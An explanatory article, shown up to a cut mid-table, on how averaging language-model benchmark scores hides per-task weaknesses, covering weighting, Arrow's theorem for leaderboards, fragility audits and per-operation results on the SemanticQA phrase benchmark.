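# Average scores and diagnostic benchmarks: how one number can hide what a language model fails at

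## Scores, averages and profiles: the three claims at issue

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text, and a benchmark is a standard test for comparing such programs. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes a benchmark as one or more datasets combined with a metric, adopted by a community of researchers as a shared way to compare methods. The dataset consists of items, which are single questions or problems, each with its own score. The metric is the rule that turns a model's answers into a number. In GSM8K, for example, an item is a grade-school math word problem and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer only if it is identical to the stored one. A model that solves 430 out of 500 such items scores 86%.

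The score on those 500 problems matters mainly because people read it as a measure of something they cannot observe directly, such as mathematical reasoning. Social scientists call such an attribute a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Construct validity is often in doubt. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% offered any evidence for it.

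Most public comparisons then combine a model's results on many items or tasks into an aggregate score, usually by taking their mean. A leaderboard is a public list that orders models by that score. *GLUE* (2018), an early suite of nine English language-understanding tasks, ranked models by a macro-average, the mean of the task scores regardless of how many items each task contains. Its successor, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), kept this method, weighting all eight of its tasks equally for lack of "a fair criterion" for weighting them differently.

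Current indexes have more elaborate weights. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the testing firm computes its Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category counts for 25%. Forty problems from a science test called CritPt make up 10% of the index, and accuracy on the 3,000 questions of a factual test called AA-Omniscience makes up another 10%, so one CritPt problem counts as much as 75 AA-Omniscience questions.

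A profile reports a model's separate scores side by side instead of combining them. *AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026) gives both a total and category scores for the models in an online gallery. In the data of 2 November 2026, Mistral Large 4 had a total of 26.0. Its category scores were 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general, all more than five points away from the total.

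### One sentence, three operations

Raschka's categories are mostly fields of work. A profile can also group scores by operation, meaning what a model must do with the material. *Revisiting a Pain in the Neck* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sentence that begins "It was not rocket science in this case to determine". A tester can ask a model to extract the idiom, and the right output is then "rocket science", copied exactly. Or the tester can supply the idiom with four possible senses and ask the model to choose one. The correct choice is "difficult problem", and "projectile knowledge" is included to catch a literal reading. The tester can also ask the model to explain the idiom in its own words, for which the reference answer is "something complex and difficult".

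The tasks all use the same sentence and idiom, but they are scored differently. A program can check whether a copied phrase or a chosen letter is correct, but it can only estimate how closely a free explanation resembles the reference, so sixty points for explaining are not necessarily equivalent to sixty for extracting. It is easy to treat "understanding the idiom" as one ability because a person who could do one of these tasks could probably do the others.

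Suppose that two models, both invented, take a test made up of the three operations in equal parts, and set the scoring problem aside:

| | Extract | Classify | Explain | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Model Y | 50 | 70 | 90 | 70 |

Models X and Y would tie on a leaderboard, but a publisher who wants software to mark every idiom in a manuscript should choose Model X, and a teacher who wants explanations for language learners should choose Model Y. This is a rank reversal, in which X does better on one task and Y on another.

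A related pattern is complementary failure, where one model succeeds and another fails. It matters to anyone who could run two models together and use each where the other fails. Real models may show less of this than the table suggests. *CogGym* (2026) compared human and machine judgments across many experiments and found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to succeed and fail on the same ones. It describes the exceptions, where one model matched people well and the other was near chance, as the most informative for diagnosis.

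### Three claims that often travel together

Liu and colleagues observe that no model did uniformly well on their benchmark. They take this to suggest operation-specific strengths "rather than a single transferable notion of phrase-level competence", and they recommend the benchmark as a diagnostic testbed rather than a leaderboard. That short passage runs through three claims, and they need different kinds of support:

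- Claim A: an average over operations discards information about the separate scores.
- Claim B: models have no single competence that carries over from one operation to the next.
- Claim C: benchmarks should therefore be diagnostic, that is, their makers should build them to show which operation a model fails at, rather than to put models in order.

Claim A is a matter of arithmetic, so no experiment could refute it. The scores 90, 70 and 50 cannot be recovered from the 70 alone, because infinitely many sets of three scores have that mean. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about underlying abilities. If a benchmark's items draw on more than one ability, two models can have the same total but different abilities. The proof works by raising one ability and lowering another so that the gains on some items offset the losses on others.

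In July 2019 the best GLUE score was 88.4, above the estimate of 87.1 for people, but Wang and colleagues noted that this system exceeded the human estimate on only four tasks. GLUE also had a separate set of sentence pairs, tagged by linguistic phenomenon, on which models scored 0.42 and people scored 0.80. On some phenomena the models were at or below chance. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) similarly cautioned that the higher SuperGLUE average of Microsoft's DeBERTa model, 90.3 against 89.8 for people, did not mean that the model was better than people at every task.

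One remedy is to report a second number alongside the mean. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) recommends HARMONY, which measures how evenly performance is spread across the parts of a benchmark. It can show that an average of 70 combines high and low scores, but it would not help anyone choose between X and Y, because they have the same three scores in a different order.

Claim B is empirical and has two versions. The first is about differences among models. If models that are good at extracting also tend to be good at classifying and explaining, then a single underlying quantity, which statisticians call a general factor, may account statistically for much of the difference between models on all three operations. The second is about transfer within one model, which is improvement on one task or operation that results from training on another.

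Scores might rise together even if practice at explaining idioms doesn't help a model to find them, because developers of the better models may train them on more of everything. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, warns that correlated scores fit "several related abilities" as well as they fit "one general ability", and suggests using changes in training to probe the difference. Still, anyone who defends the first version of claim B has to account for strong correlations. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks.

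### Why the first claim does not establish the second

A toy case shows that claim A can hold without claim B. Every model in it has a single ability, a number *a*. Extraction is easy, classification middling and explanation hard, so a model scores *a* + 20, *a* and *a* − 20 on them. A model with *a* = 70 gets 90, 70 and 50, the same scores as Model X, and one with *a* = 75 gets 95, 75 and 55. Every profile is uneven, even though each model has only one competence and all of it carries over between operations. Claim A is still true, because the three scores can't be recovered from the mean alone. But anyone who also knows how hard each operation is can work out the whole profile from the mean.

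Model Y cannot occur in this imaginary world. So uneven scores within one model are no evidence for claim B, because the operations may differ in difficulty. Rank reversals between models are better evidence, but they also need checking. A reversal can arise by chance when a test has few items. It can also come from something the test wasn't meant to measure. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require particular output formats, which can be difficult for models in their own right. For example, a model that can identify which words form the idiom will still fail an exact-match test if it returns the whole clause.

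A stronger case for separate abilities would use more than one test of each. If extracting and explaining are distinct, two tests of extraction should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of explanation (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats these two requirements as the core of construct validity as originally formulated. A table with one extraction score and one explanation score per model cannot meet these requirements.

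### Why the third claim can stand without the second

Claim C is a design choice, and it depends less on its premises than the word "therefore" suggests. In the world with one ability, the model with *a* = 70 fails half of the explanation items. No rank reversal exists in that world and all training transfers, but a company about to sell the model as a tutor would still want to know about this weakness before launch. The company could infer it from the mean only if somebody had first measured how hard each operation is, which requires a test with separate scores.

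Bean and colleagues also give a reason for splitting scores that does not depend on transfer. In 61.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed, the makers defined what they wanted to measure as a composite of several parts. Bean and colleagues argue that testing each part separately makes the results clearer and easier to interpret, though they allow that a combined measure can be useful where no single measure is adequate.

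Conversely, claim B could be true and a ranking could still be the right product for some users. Someone who needs one model for all three operations in equal measure has good reason to look at the mean. A subscore, the score for one operation, is also more affected by chance than the total score because it is based on fewer items. If a benchmark has 300 items split equally among three operations, each subscore is based on only 100.

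The two designs are also compatible. *GLUE* published its leaderboard and its tagged sentence pairs on the same site, and offered the pairs "not as a benchmark, but as an analysis tool".

### What a single number is for

The wish for one number is older than language models, and Raji and colleagues trace it to the buying of computers. In 1962, a set of commercial reports began to compare machines on standard prototype tasks, so that buyers didn't have to weigh every feature of every vendor's product. Someone who must pick one language model is in the same position. Choosing requires ranking the candidates, so a buyer who starts from a profile still has to decide how much each part of it counts.

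People who track progress over years have a different problem, because a benchmark distinguishes between models only while their scores are in the middle range, and models now pass through that range quickly. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits a statistical model to about 40 benchmarks and 200 language models. It gives each language model one capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. Epoch AI acknowledges that a single capability number is "over-simplified" but uses one because a long-run trend needs a common scale.

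A single score is also easier to communicate than a profile. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, technology executives cite their company's score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, in presentations to shareholders. Economists see the same appeal in country rankings. *Composite Indicators of Country Performance*, an OECD paper, grants that the indexes behind such rankings summarize a large amount of information in a form that people easily understand, but cautions that they can also be "misleading and easily manipulated".

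Artificial Analysis makes the strongest claim for its own total. The firm accepts that its Intelligence Index may not apply directly to every use, but is confident that no other metric gives a more useful comparison of language models. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* also describes indexes for single professions, which instead weight each capability by how often it comes up in that field's work. The index for finance and accounting gives 30% of its weight to multi-step tasks with tools, such as building a spreadsheet, and 25% to business knowledge.

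## What averaging does: the mathematics, and re-analyses of real leaderboards

The percentages in Artificial Analysis' finance index are weights, and an aggregate score of this kind is a weighted sum. If a model scores s₁, s₂, …, sₖ on k tasks, its aggregate is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ,

where the weights add up to 1. A macro-average like GLUE's sets each weight to 1/k. The gap between two models is also a weighted sum, because each task contributes its weight times the gap on that task. The weights therefore work as exchange rates. In the finance index, a model that loses one point on multi-step tasks with tools can make it up with 1.2 points on business knowledge.

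Averaging lets a model's strengths offset its weaknesses. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a model that scores 0.92 on reasoning, 0.41 on factuality, 0.95 on fluency and 0.88 on coherence. The mean is 0.79, which looks respectable even though the model gets most of its facts wrong. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, call this principle compensatory and doubt that good results on one task should always make up for bad results on another.

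### Weights that nobody chose

If a benchmark's score is an average over all items instead of over tasks, each task counts in proportion to its number of items. Suppose the idiom test has 800 extraction items, 150 classification items and 50 explanation items. Model X, the better extractor, then scores 85 and Model Y scores 55, although they tied at 70 when the tasks had equal weight. One remedy is to cap the number of items in each task. *HELM Arabic* (2025), a leaderboard from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, uses at most 1,000 randomly sampled items from each subset to reduce such imbalances.

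The choice of metrics also affects how much each task counts. A task on which all models get similar scores can hardly affect the ranking, whatever its official weight. A clear example is the leaderboard for long inputs that Stanford CRFM published in September 2025, which averages five tasks scored with four different metrics. The last column below shows each task's range of scores divided by five, which is the largest gap the task can create between two models' means.

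| Task | Lowest score | Highest score | Largest effect on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answerable from one passage | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.064 |
| Questions that need several passages | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.070 |
| Multiple-choice questions on a novel | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.050 |
| Summary of a novel | 0.110 | 0.176 | 0.013 |
| Finding one of several identical requests | 0.099 | 0.256 | 0.031 |

The metric for summaries is ROUGE-L, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference summary and rarely comes near 1. Each of the five tasks nominally counts for 20% of the average, but summarizing has about a fifth of the influence of the multi-passage questions. Llama 4 Scout wrote the best summaries by this metric but came eighth of eleven overall.

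Rescaling scores can change the order of models. Amazon Nova Premier is just ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite on the published mean, 0.500 to 0.497. Rescaling every column so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1 puts Flash Lite ahead, 0.58 to 0.54. Neither version is the correct one, and a drawback of the rescaled version is that its scores depend on which models are in the table.

The mix of easy and hard items also gives a benchmark hidden weights. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) place every item on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest) and treat a benchmark as a distribution over that scale. A model's score is then the average of its success rates at each level of difficulty, weighted by the share of items at that level. Suppose Model V solves 90% of easy items and 50% of hard ones, while Model W solves 96% and 30%.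 On a benchmark with four easy items for every hard one, W leads slightly, 82.8 to 82.0. With equal numbers of easy and hard items, V leads 70 to 63.

Sun and colleagues prove a limit on this kind of distortion. A benchmark can misstate the gap between two models by at most the distance between its distribution and the one a user cares about, multiplied by the steepest rate at which the gap can change with difficulty. The distance is how far items would have to move along the difficulty scale, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. If the gap under the user's distribution is larger than this limit, the benchmark will rank the two models correctly.

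They then estimated difficulties for 25 benchmarks, in most cases from the answers of 12 language models, and compared each benchmark with an even spread. In ten of them, the average item would have to move by at least a tenth of the scale to match it. This doesn't mean that the ten are badly built, because an even spread is only a default for users who have no target of their own. Gaps in coverage are harder to excuse, because a model that improves only within a gap may show almost no change in its score. Eight benchmarks had an empty stretch covering a tenth of the scale or more. These include both small and larger benchmarks. AIME24, which has only 30 competition math problems, has a largest gap of 0.179, and HumanEval, with 164 programming problems, has a gap of 0.165.

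### When a total is enough

There is one well-known case in which a total loses nothing that matters. Sun and colleagues estimate difficulty with the one-parameter logistic model, also called the Rasch model. It gives each language model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, and the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

The odds of success are then e^(θ − b). To get the probability of a whole pattern of right and wrong answers, one multiplies the probabilities of the single answers, assuming that they are independent once θ is fixed. Every solved item contributes a factor e^(θ − b), and every item, solved or not, contributes a factor 1 / (1 + e^(θ − b)). If R is the number of correct answers, the product is

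e^(θR) × e^−(sum of the difficulties of the solved items) × (a term that is the same for every pattern).

The first factor is the only one that contains both ability θ and the answers, and it depends on the answers only through the total R. Two models with the same total therefore get the same estimate of θ, whichever items they solved. Statisticians call such a total a sufficient statistic.

For example, suppose every model's odds of solving an easy item are nine times its odds of solving a hard one. Among models that solve exactly one of the two, 90% will have solved the easy one. This is true of weak and strong models alike, so once we know that a model solved exactly one item, knowing which one adds no information about its ability.

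The total is sufficient only if all items measure one ability and separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply. If some items separate them more sharply, the right summary is a total that gives those items more weight. If models can guess, as on multiple-choice tests, no simple total is sufficient. When the total is sufficient, true rank reversals cannot occur, as in the one-ability world described earlier. Models X and Y could then both exist only as flukes of a short test, and the information that the total discards is mostly noise.

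### Ranks instead of scores

When metrics have incompatible scales, a benchmark can keep only the order of the models on each task. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, call such benchmarks ordinal and benchmarks that average scores cardinal. The usual ordinal rule is the mean win rate, which is the probability that a model ranks above a randomly chosen opponent on a randomly chosen task. The best-known benchmark to use it was Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, an open-source framework for testing models on many tasks and metrics.

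Win rates remove the problem with ROUGE-L, but they don't reflect the size of each win or loss. A model that beats its only rival by one point on two tasks and loses by 40 on a third has a win rate of two thirds, even though its mean score is almost 13 points lower than the rival's.

The choice of rule affects real leaderboards. Rofin and colleagues re-ranked GLUE and SuperGLUE with five rules from voting theory. All five kept the system with the highest mean score in first place on GLUE, but three of them put a different system first on SuperGLUE. The human baseline rose by up to 13 places on GLUE, partly because it ranked first on several tasks and some of the rules give extra credit for first places.

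When models are ranked by win rate, the order of two models can depend on a third. Zhang and Hardt show this with nine tasks and three models, here called P, Q and R, and then add a fourth, N.

| Tasks | Order before | Order after N joins |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, N, R |
| 5–7 | Q, R, P | Q, N, R, P |
| 8–9 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, N |

Before N is added, P and Q have 10 wins each and R has 7. Afterwards Q has 19 and P has 16, although the results for P, Q and R haven't changed on any task. (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for P, a slip that doesn't affect the order.)

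This happens because N ranks directly behind Q on every task, as a slightly worse copy of Q would. Q beats N on all nine tasks, while P beats it on only six. If N were a slightly worse copy of P instead, P would lead by 19 wins to 13. So a developer could raise a model's mean win rate by releasing a weaker version of it.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found the same effect in HELM's records. They ranked 15 models on high school world history by their average rank in accuracy, running time and answer length. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude 3 Opus. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it worsened only Claude 3 Opus's rank in running time. They found such flips in 44 of 57 subjects.

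### Arrow's theorem with tasks as voters

A cleverer way of combining ranks would not remove the problem entirely. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can meet a short list of reasonable demands at once. Zhang and Hardt apply the theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. With at least three of each, no ordinal benchmark can satisfy all of these conditions:

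- Non-dictatorship: no single task always determines the final order.
- Pareto efficiency: a model that ranks above another on every task also ranks above it overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.
- Universality: the rule yields a ranking for every possible combination of task rankings.

Mean win rate fails the third condition. Comparing models only in pairs, with the majority of tasks deciding each pair, avoids this but fails the fourth condition, because the majorities can form a cycle. In the example above, P beats Q on six of the nine tasks, Q beats R on seven, and R beats P on five, so the comparisons produce no ranking.

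Mean scores escape the theorem because they use the size of the gaps between models and not only their order. Adding a model doesn't change the other models' means. When Rofin and colleagues added GLUE systems to a leaderboard one at a time, the mean never reordered the first two, while the Borda count, which is equivalent to mean win rate, reordered them about eight times per run on average. Perhaps this is part of why the HELM leaderboards that Stanford CRFM released in September and December 2025 report mean scores, unlike the original. The change removes the dependence on other models but brings back the dependence on scales, which the table of long-input tasks shows. HELM has been in maintenance mode since June 1, 2026.

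Zhang and Hardt also looked for a counterpart of Arrow's problem in cardinal benchmarks. In their test, they replace the correct answers to some of a task's items with random ones. This moves the models' scores on that task towards chance level, keeping their order but shrinking the gaps between them, which amounts to giving the task a lower weight. They then search for the mix of noise across tasks that disturbs the overall ranking most. For ordinal benchmarks, they search instead for the most disruptive set of extra models.

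They compared this sensitivity with diversity, a measure of how much the models' ranking varies from task to task. Diversity is 0 if the ranking is the same on every task and 1 if the rankings are as unrelated as random ones. SuperGLUE had a diversity of 0.13, and the worst mix of noise reversed 12% of all pairs of models. Among the top 100 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined tests of common sense, math, science and other subjects, diversity was 0.82 and the worst mix reversed 54% of pairs. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 across the cardinal benchmarks, which included some artificial ones, and 0.61 across the ordinal benchmarks.

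These are worst cases, and the noise could remove nearly all of a task's correct answers, so the term "irrelevant change" understates it. The correlation is also partly built in. If the models rank in the same order on every task, no reweighting can change that order, and if the order differs between tasks, some reweighting usually can. The result is still useful to anyone choosing between a total score and a profile of separate scores, because it shows that an aggregate ranking is most stable when the separate rankings would add little to it.

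### Rankings that escape the theorem

Gordienko and colleagues reply that universality is too strong a requirement, because a benchmark's rule only has to work for the combinations of rankings that occur, not every conceivable one. If these combinations have enough structure, majority voting between pairs of models gives a consistent order and satisfies Arrow's other conditions.

The best-known structure is single-peakedness. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be arranged along a line so that each voter's ranking falls steadily on both sides of its top choice. Model size might provide such a line. A speed metric may rank the smallest models highest, while accuracy may peak at a medium or large size. If the rankings are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority voting cannot produce a cycle.

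For three models there is a quick check, which is whether at least one of them is never last. P, Q and R fail it, since each is last on some of the nine tasks. Gordienko and colleagues give an example that passes, from a subject called human aging:

| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4-1106 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 |
| Time | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-4-1106 |
| Length | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-1106 |

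Each metric has a different favorite, but GPT-4-0613 is never last, and it beats each of the others by two metrics to one.

Gordienko and colleagues treat metrics as the voters, whereas Zhang and Hardt treated tasks as the voters. They tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics on HELM's version of MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. In 40.9% of the combinations, the rankings were single-peaked in every subject. The share was 99% when all the metrics measured accuracy and 33% when they included speed or length. The accuracy metrics were four ways of checking whether the answer matches the stored one, so their near-unanimity is unsurprising. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, only 4 of 80 datasets met any of the sufficient conditions that Gordienko and colleagues studied, although majority voting produced a consistent ranking on 40.

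Arrow's theorem can be escaped, then, but most easily where the voters hardly disagree. Each benchmark's makers would have to check whether operations such as extracting, classifying and explaining give single-peaked rankings. Even a consistent ranking doesn't record that GPT-4-1106 was the most accurate of the three, or by how much.

### How often a lead depends on a few tasks

All of this shows what can go wrong. Oh (2026), in *Position*, measured how often leads on real leaderboards are fragile. The audit covers ten leaderboards as they stood in 2025, two of them for language models and the others for speech recognition, images, video, tables and time series. Oh took up to 20 of the best models on each, formed all possible pairs, and ran three checks on the model with the better mean:

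- Effect size: is its average lead more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the lead across tasks?
- Win rate: is it better on more than 60% of the tasks?
- Breakdown point: would one have to remove more than 20% of the tasks to reverse the order?

The breakdown point comes from robust statistics. Suppose one model loses to another by 2 points on each of nine tasks and wins by 20 points on a tenth. Its mean is 0.2 points higher, but it falls behind if the tenth task is removed, so the breakdown point is one task in ten, or 0.1. Because the removed tasks are chosen to hurt the leader as much as possible, the breakdown point measures how concentrated a lead is, not what would happen if tasks were dropped at random.

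Oh calls a comparison fragile if the leader fails at least one check. On six of the ten leaderboards, more than half of the comparisons were fragile:

| Leaderboard | Field | Fragile comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | Language models | 39% |
| Open VLM | Images and language | 42% |
| LiveBench | Language models | 44% |
| Open ASR | Speech recognition | 46% |
| VBench | Video generation | 54% |
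| TabArena (three parts) | Tabular data | 58–61% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute errors | Time series | 62% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared errors | Time series | 75% |

The language-model leaderboards are among the more stable ones, although two in five is still a lot. On HELM MMLU, fragility was highest among the top ten models, which is where people look for a winner. The two time-series rows use the same models and data, but one squares the errors. Squaring lets a few very bad predictions dominate the mean, and this alone adds 13 percentage points.

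Adding more tasks didn't help on HELM MMLU, where the rate was about the same whether Oh used 7 subjects or all 57. Oh takes this as a sign that the subjects really differ. But the audit doesn't separate real differences from weak evidence, and Oh leaves that question open. A lead can fail the win-rate check because the second model is better at most subjects, or because the two are nearly equal and chance decides many of the comparisons.

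Oh also considers the objection that practitioners only want the best model on average. He accepts that mean scores help people find good models, but rejects the inference that a model with a higher mean is generally superior. For example, a school that picks a chemistry tutor by its total MMLU score may end up with one that is weak in chemistry.

### Steady models and brilliant ones

In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) added invented models to TabArena, a real leaderboard of 27 models that make predictions from tables of data, such as a customer's age and income. These are not language models, but the leaderboard's arithmetic is the same.

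An invented model that came sixth on each of the 51 datasets finished first overall by average rank and by Elo, a rating that rises with wins over other models, as in chess. Another invented model came first on some datasets and last on the rest. Even when it was first on more than half of them, it missed the top ten on four of the leaderboard's five metrics. Adding one invented model makes 28 entrants, so a model that is first on half of the datasets and last on the other half has an average rank of 14.5. The model that always came sixth has an average rank of 6, and none of the real models ranks that high so consistently.

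No real model is as extreme as these two, but milder versions exist. When TabArena first came out, a model called RealMLP led its leaderboard. Tschalzev and colleagues found that RealMLP performed best on only two datasets and owed its position mostly to avoiding bad results. They also found that nine of the 27 models were "irreplaceable", meaning that each had at least one dataset on which no other model statistically matched it. Some of these nine ranked poorly overall.

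Tschalzev and colleagues don't conclude that the leaderboard is wrong. A steady model is a good default for someone who has to pick one model for every task, but the leaderboard is a poor guide for someone who can choose a different model for each. Some aggregates don't favor steadiness. A mean of raw scores can favor an uneven model, as in the example of the model that loses nine tasks and leads because of the tenth.

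### Measuring how representative an average is

The HARMONY measure from *The Flaw of Averages* applies to a single benchmark instead of a comparison between models. Its calculation begins by sorting items into clusters on which a given model behaves similarly, judging by the probabilities that it assigns to possible answers. Each cluster gets a mass p that depends on its share of the items, w, and on how close its accuracy is to the overall mean:

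p ∝ w × exp(−((accuracy − mean) / b)²).

The width b grows with the typical spread of the clusters' accuracies. HARMONY is the entropy of the clusters' masses, scaled to be 1 when they are all equal and close to 0 when one cluster has almost all the mass.

The study covers 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 open models. The researchers removed items that were very similar to others, removing more where HARMONY was low. Accuracy hardly changed on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with high HARMONY. On PubMedQA, which is about medical research, it shifted substantially, and in many cases significantly in the statistical sense. A PubMedQA score therefore depends a good deal on how many near-duplicates of each kind of question the benchmark contains. The researchers also followed two small models through training. HARMONY first dipped and then rose steadily while overall accuracy changed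 only slightly, so the change in the spread of results was barely visible in the average.

HARMONY can miss uneven ability, though, and it can also be low when ability is even. Model X, which scores 90, 70 and 50 on three equal parts, gets 0.98, close to the maximum. The width b grows with the spread, so even a gap of 40 points counts as ordinary. Conversely, if a benchmark has one cluster with 90% of the items and another with 10%, a model that scores 70 on both gets a HARMONY of only 0.47, although the mean describes both clusters perfectly. The measure depends both on how evenly the items are divided among clusters and on how evenly the model performs across them. *The Flaw of Averages* acknowledges this and presents HARMONY as a complement to separate scores, not a replacement.

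### Ranking by the weakest task

Ranking models by their worst result is the most direct way to check for failures that an average hides. Gilda and Gilda did this with HELM Lite, an archived leaderboard with 54 models and ten tasks, including school math, medicine, law and translation. The rankings by average and by worst result were similar overall, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but their top fives had no model in common, and one model moved by 21 places. On the newer HELM Capabilities, with 22 models and five tasks, four of the top five stayed the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fifth to twelfth because it scored 0.28 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level math problems.

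The result for HELM Lite is less dramatic than it sounds, because ranking models by their lowest score largely meant ranking them by translation. The translation task uses BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with a reference translation and gives low scores even to good translations. Gilda and Gilda report that the typical lowest score was a BLEU of 0.26, while scores on other tasks were above 0.9. This is the ROUGE-L problem in reverse. A metric with low, closely bunched scores can determine the whole ranking under the weakest-task rule, even though it has almost no influence in a mean.

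Putting all metrics on a comparable scale would help with this, but the weakest-task rule would still be no more neutral than the mean. Take a third invented model, Z, that scores 65 on extracting, classifying and explaining. Z loses to X on the mean, 65 to 70, but wins on the weakest task, 65 to 50. Which is better depends on whether X's 90 for extracting makes up for its 50 for explaining, and no calculation can settle that. Rofin and colleagues connect the mean to utilitarian welfare, where a society's total welfare counts, and the minimum to egalitarian welfare, where the position of its worst-off counts.

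Gilda and Gilda expect critics to call their rule too conservative, since a model that excels at nine tasks out of ten would get no credit for any of them. They accept the point and respond by treating the minimum as one end of a range. They sort a model's scores from best to worst and weight each score by its position. Putting all the weight on the worst score gives the minimum, which they call a pessimism of 1. Equal weights give the mean, at 0.5, and putting all the weight on the best score gives the maximum, at 0. They object to using 0.5 without saying so. For safety-critical uses they recommend the minimum as the default, arguing that overrating a model does more harm there than underrating it.

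They also suggest a way to choose that depends less on temperament. If failure on one task makes success on another worthless, the tasks are in series, and the lowest score should dominate the overall score. For example, a fluent and coherent answer is of little use if it is false. If the tasks are independent, as with performance in English and in Spanish, doing well on one is useful even if the model does badly on the other. The same test can have either structure, depending on the user. A program that first finds the idioms in a text and then explains them needs both steps to work, so it cannot succeed more often than its weaker step does. A publisher who only wants idioms marked does not need the explanations.

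No setting of the pessimism parameter helps that publisher. Sorting the scores removes their labels, so X and Y tie at every setting, as they do under HARMONY. Only a rule that weights extraction and explanation differently can separate them, and setting those weights requires knowing what the model is for.

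## One test of phrase meaning, operation by operation

Models X and Y are invented, but two real models nearly match their pattern on SemanticQA, the benchmark behind the "rocket science" example. Liu and colleagues built it to test how language models handle phrases that behave as units. They publish a separate score for every model on every task, so readers can check how far the scores support their suggestion that models have no single transferable skill with phrases.

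### Four types of phrase, three operations

SemanticQA covers four types of phrase. The meaning of an idiom doesn't follow from its individual words. Noun compounds leave the relation between two nouns unstated, so a reader has to work out that a "ruler line" is a line drawn with a ruler. Collocations are words that are commonly used together, such as "heavy rain". Verbal constructions, such as "clicked on", are built around a verb. The table gives a sample item for each task.

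| Phrase type | Extract | Classify | Explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idioms | "not worth a plug nickel" | Choose the sense of "Silver Lining" in a company name | "turning point" |
| Collocations | "alarm clock rings" | Name the relation in "violent storm" (intensity) | "baseless accusation" |
| Noun compounds | "Paris fashion" | Judge how literal "fair play" is | "ruler line" |
| Verbal constructions | "clicked on" | – | – |

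That makes ten tasks but twelve scores, because Liu and colleagues report separate scores for three types of verbal construction: verb-particle constructions ("clicked on"), light-verb constructions ("pay a visit", where the noun carries most of the meaning), and verbal idioms ("break the ice").

An extracted phrase counts as correct only if the whole phrase matches the stored answer. The classification score is the percentage of correct choices. For explanations, the main results use METEOR, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference explanation. It accepts synonyms and other forms of the same word, and penalizes missing words more than extra ones. Liu and colleagues also report BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words in context, so an answer in different words can still score well.

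The "rocket science" sentence illustrates all three operations, but the benchmark's tasks mostly use different sentences from different datasets. The 273 items for classifying idioms come from one dataset, the 447 for extracting them come from another, and the items for explaining them come from two more. For noun compounds, the benchmark has 720 sentences for extraction but only 110 items for explanation, and ChatGPT wrote the sentences for those 110.

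"Classify" also means something different for each type of phrase. With an idiom, the model picks a meaning. With a collocation, it picks one of eight abstract relations from a linguistic theory, such as "intense" or "non-genuine". With a noun compound, it judges how far the meaning follows from the two nouns. A linguist might well be good at one of these tasks and mediocre at another.

### Two models with almost the same average

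Liu and colleagues' main results cover six models from 2025, each tested with no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and with three or five (few-shot). In the zero-shot tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 averages 50.1 over the twelve scores and OpenAI's o3 averages 49.9, so a leaderboard would show them practically tied. But Claude scores 77.2 to o3's 45.7 for explaining noun compounds, while o3 extracts 62.9% of noun compounds to Claude's 45.1%.

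Liu and colleagues don't publish averages over the twelve scores, so the ones below are simple means calculated from their results. These averages mix percentages of correct answers with METEOR or BERTScore, which makes them a poor measure of how good a model is, but they show how much a ranking can depend on the treatment of one operation.

| Model (zero-shot) | All twelve scores | Nine scores, without explanations | All twelve, with BERTScore instead of METEOR |
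|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.8 | 61.4 | 68.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.1 | 52.5 | 61.9 |
| o3 | 49.9 | 56.1 | 64.6 |
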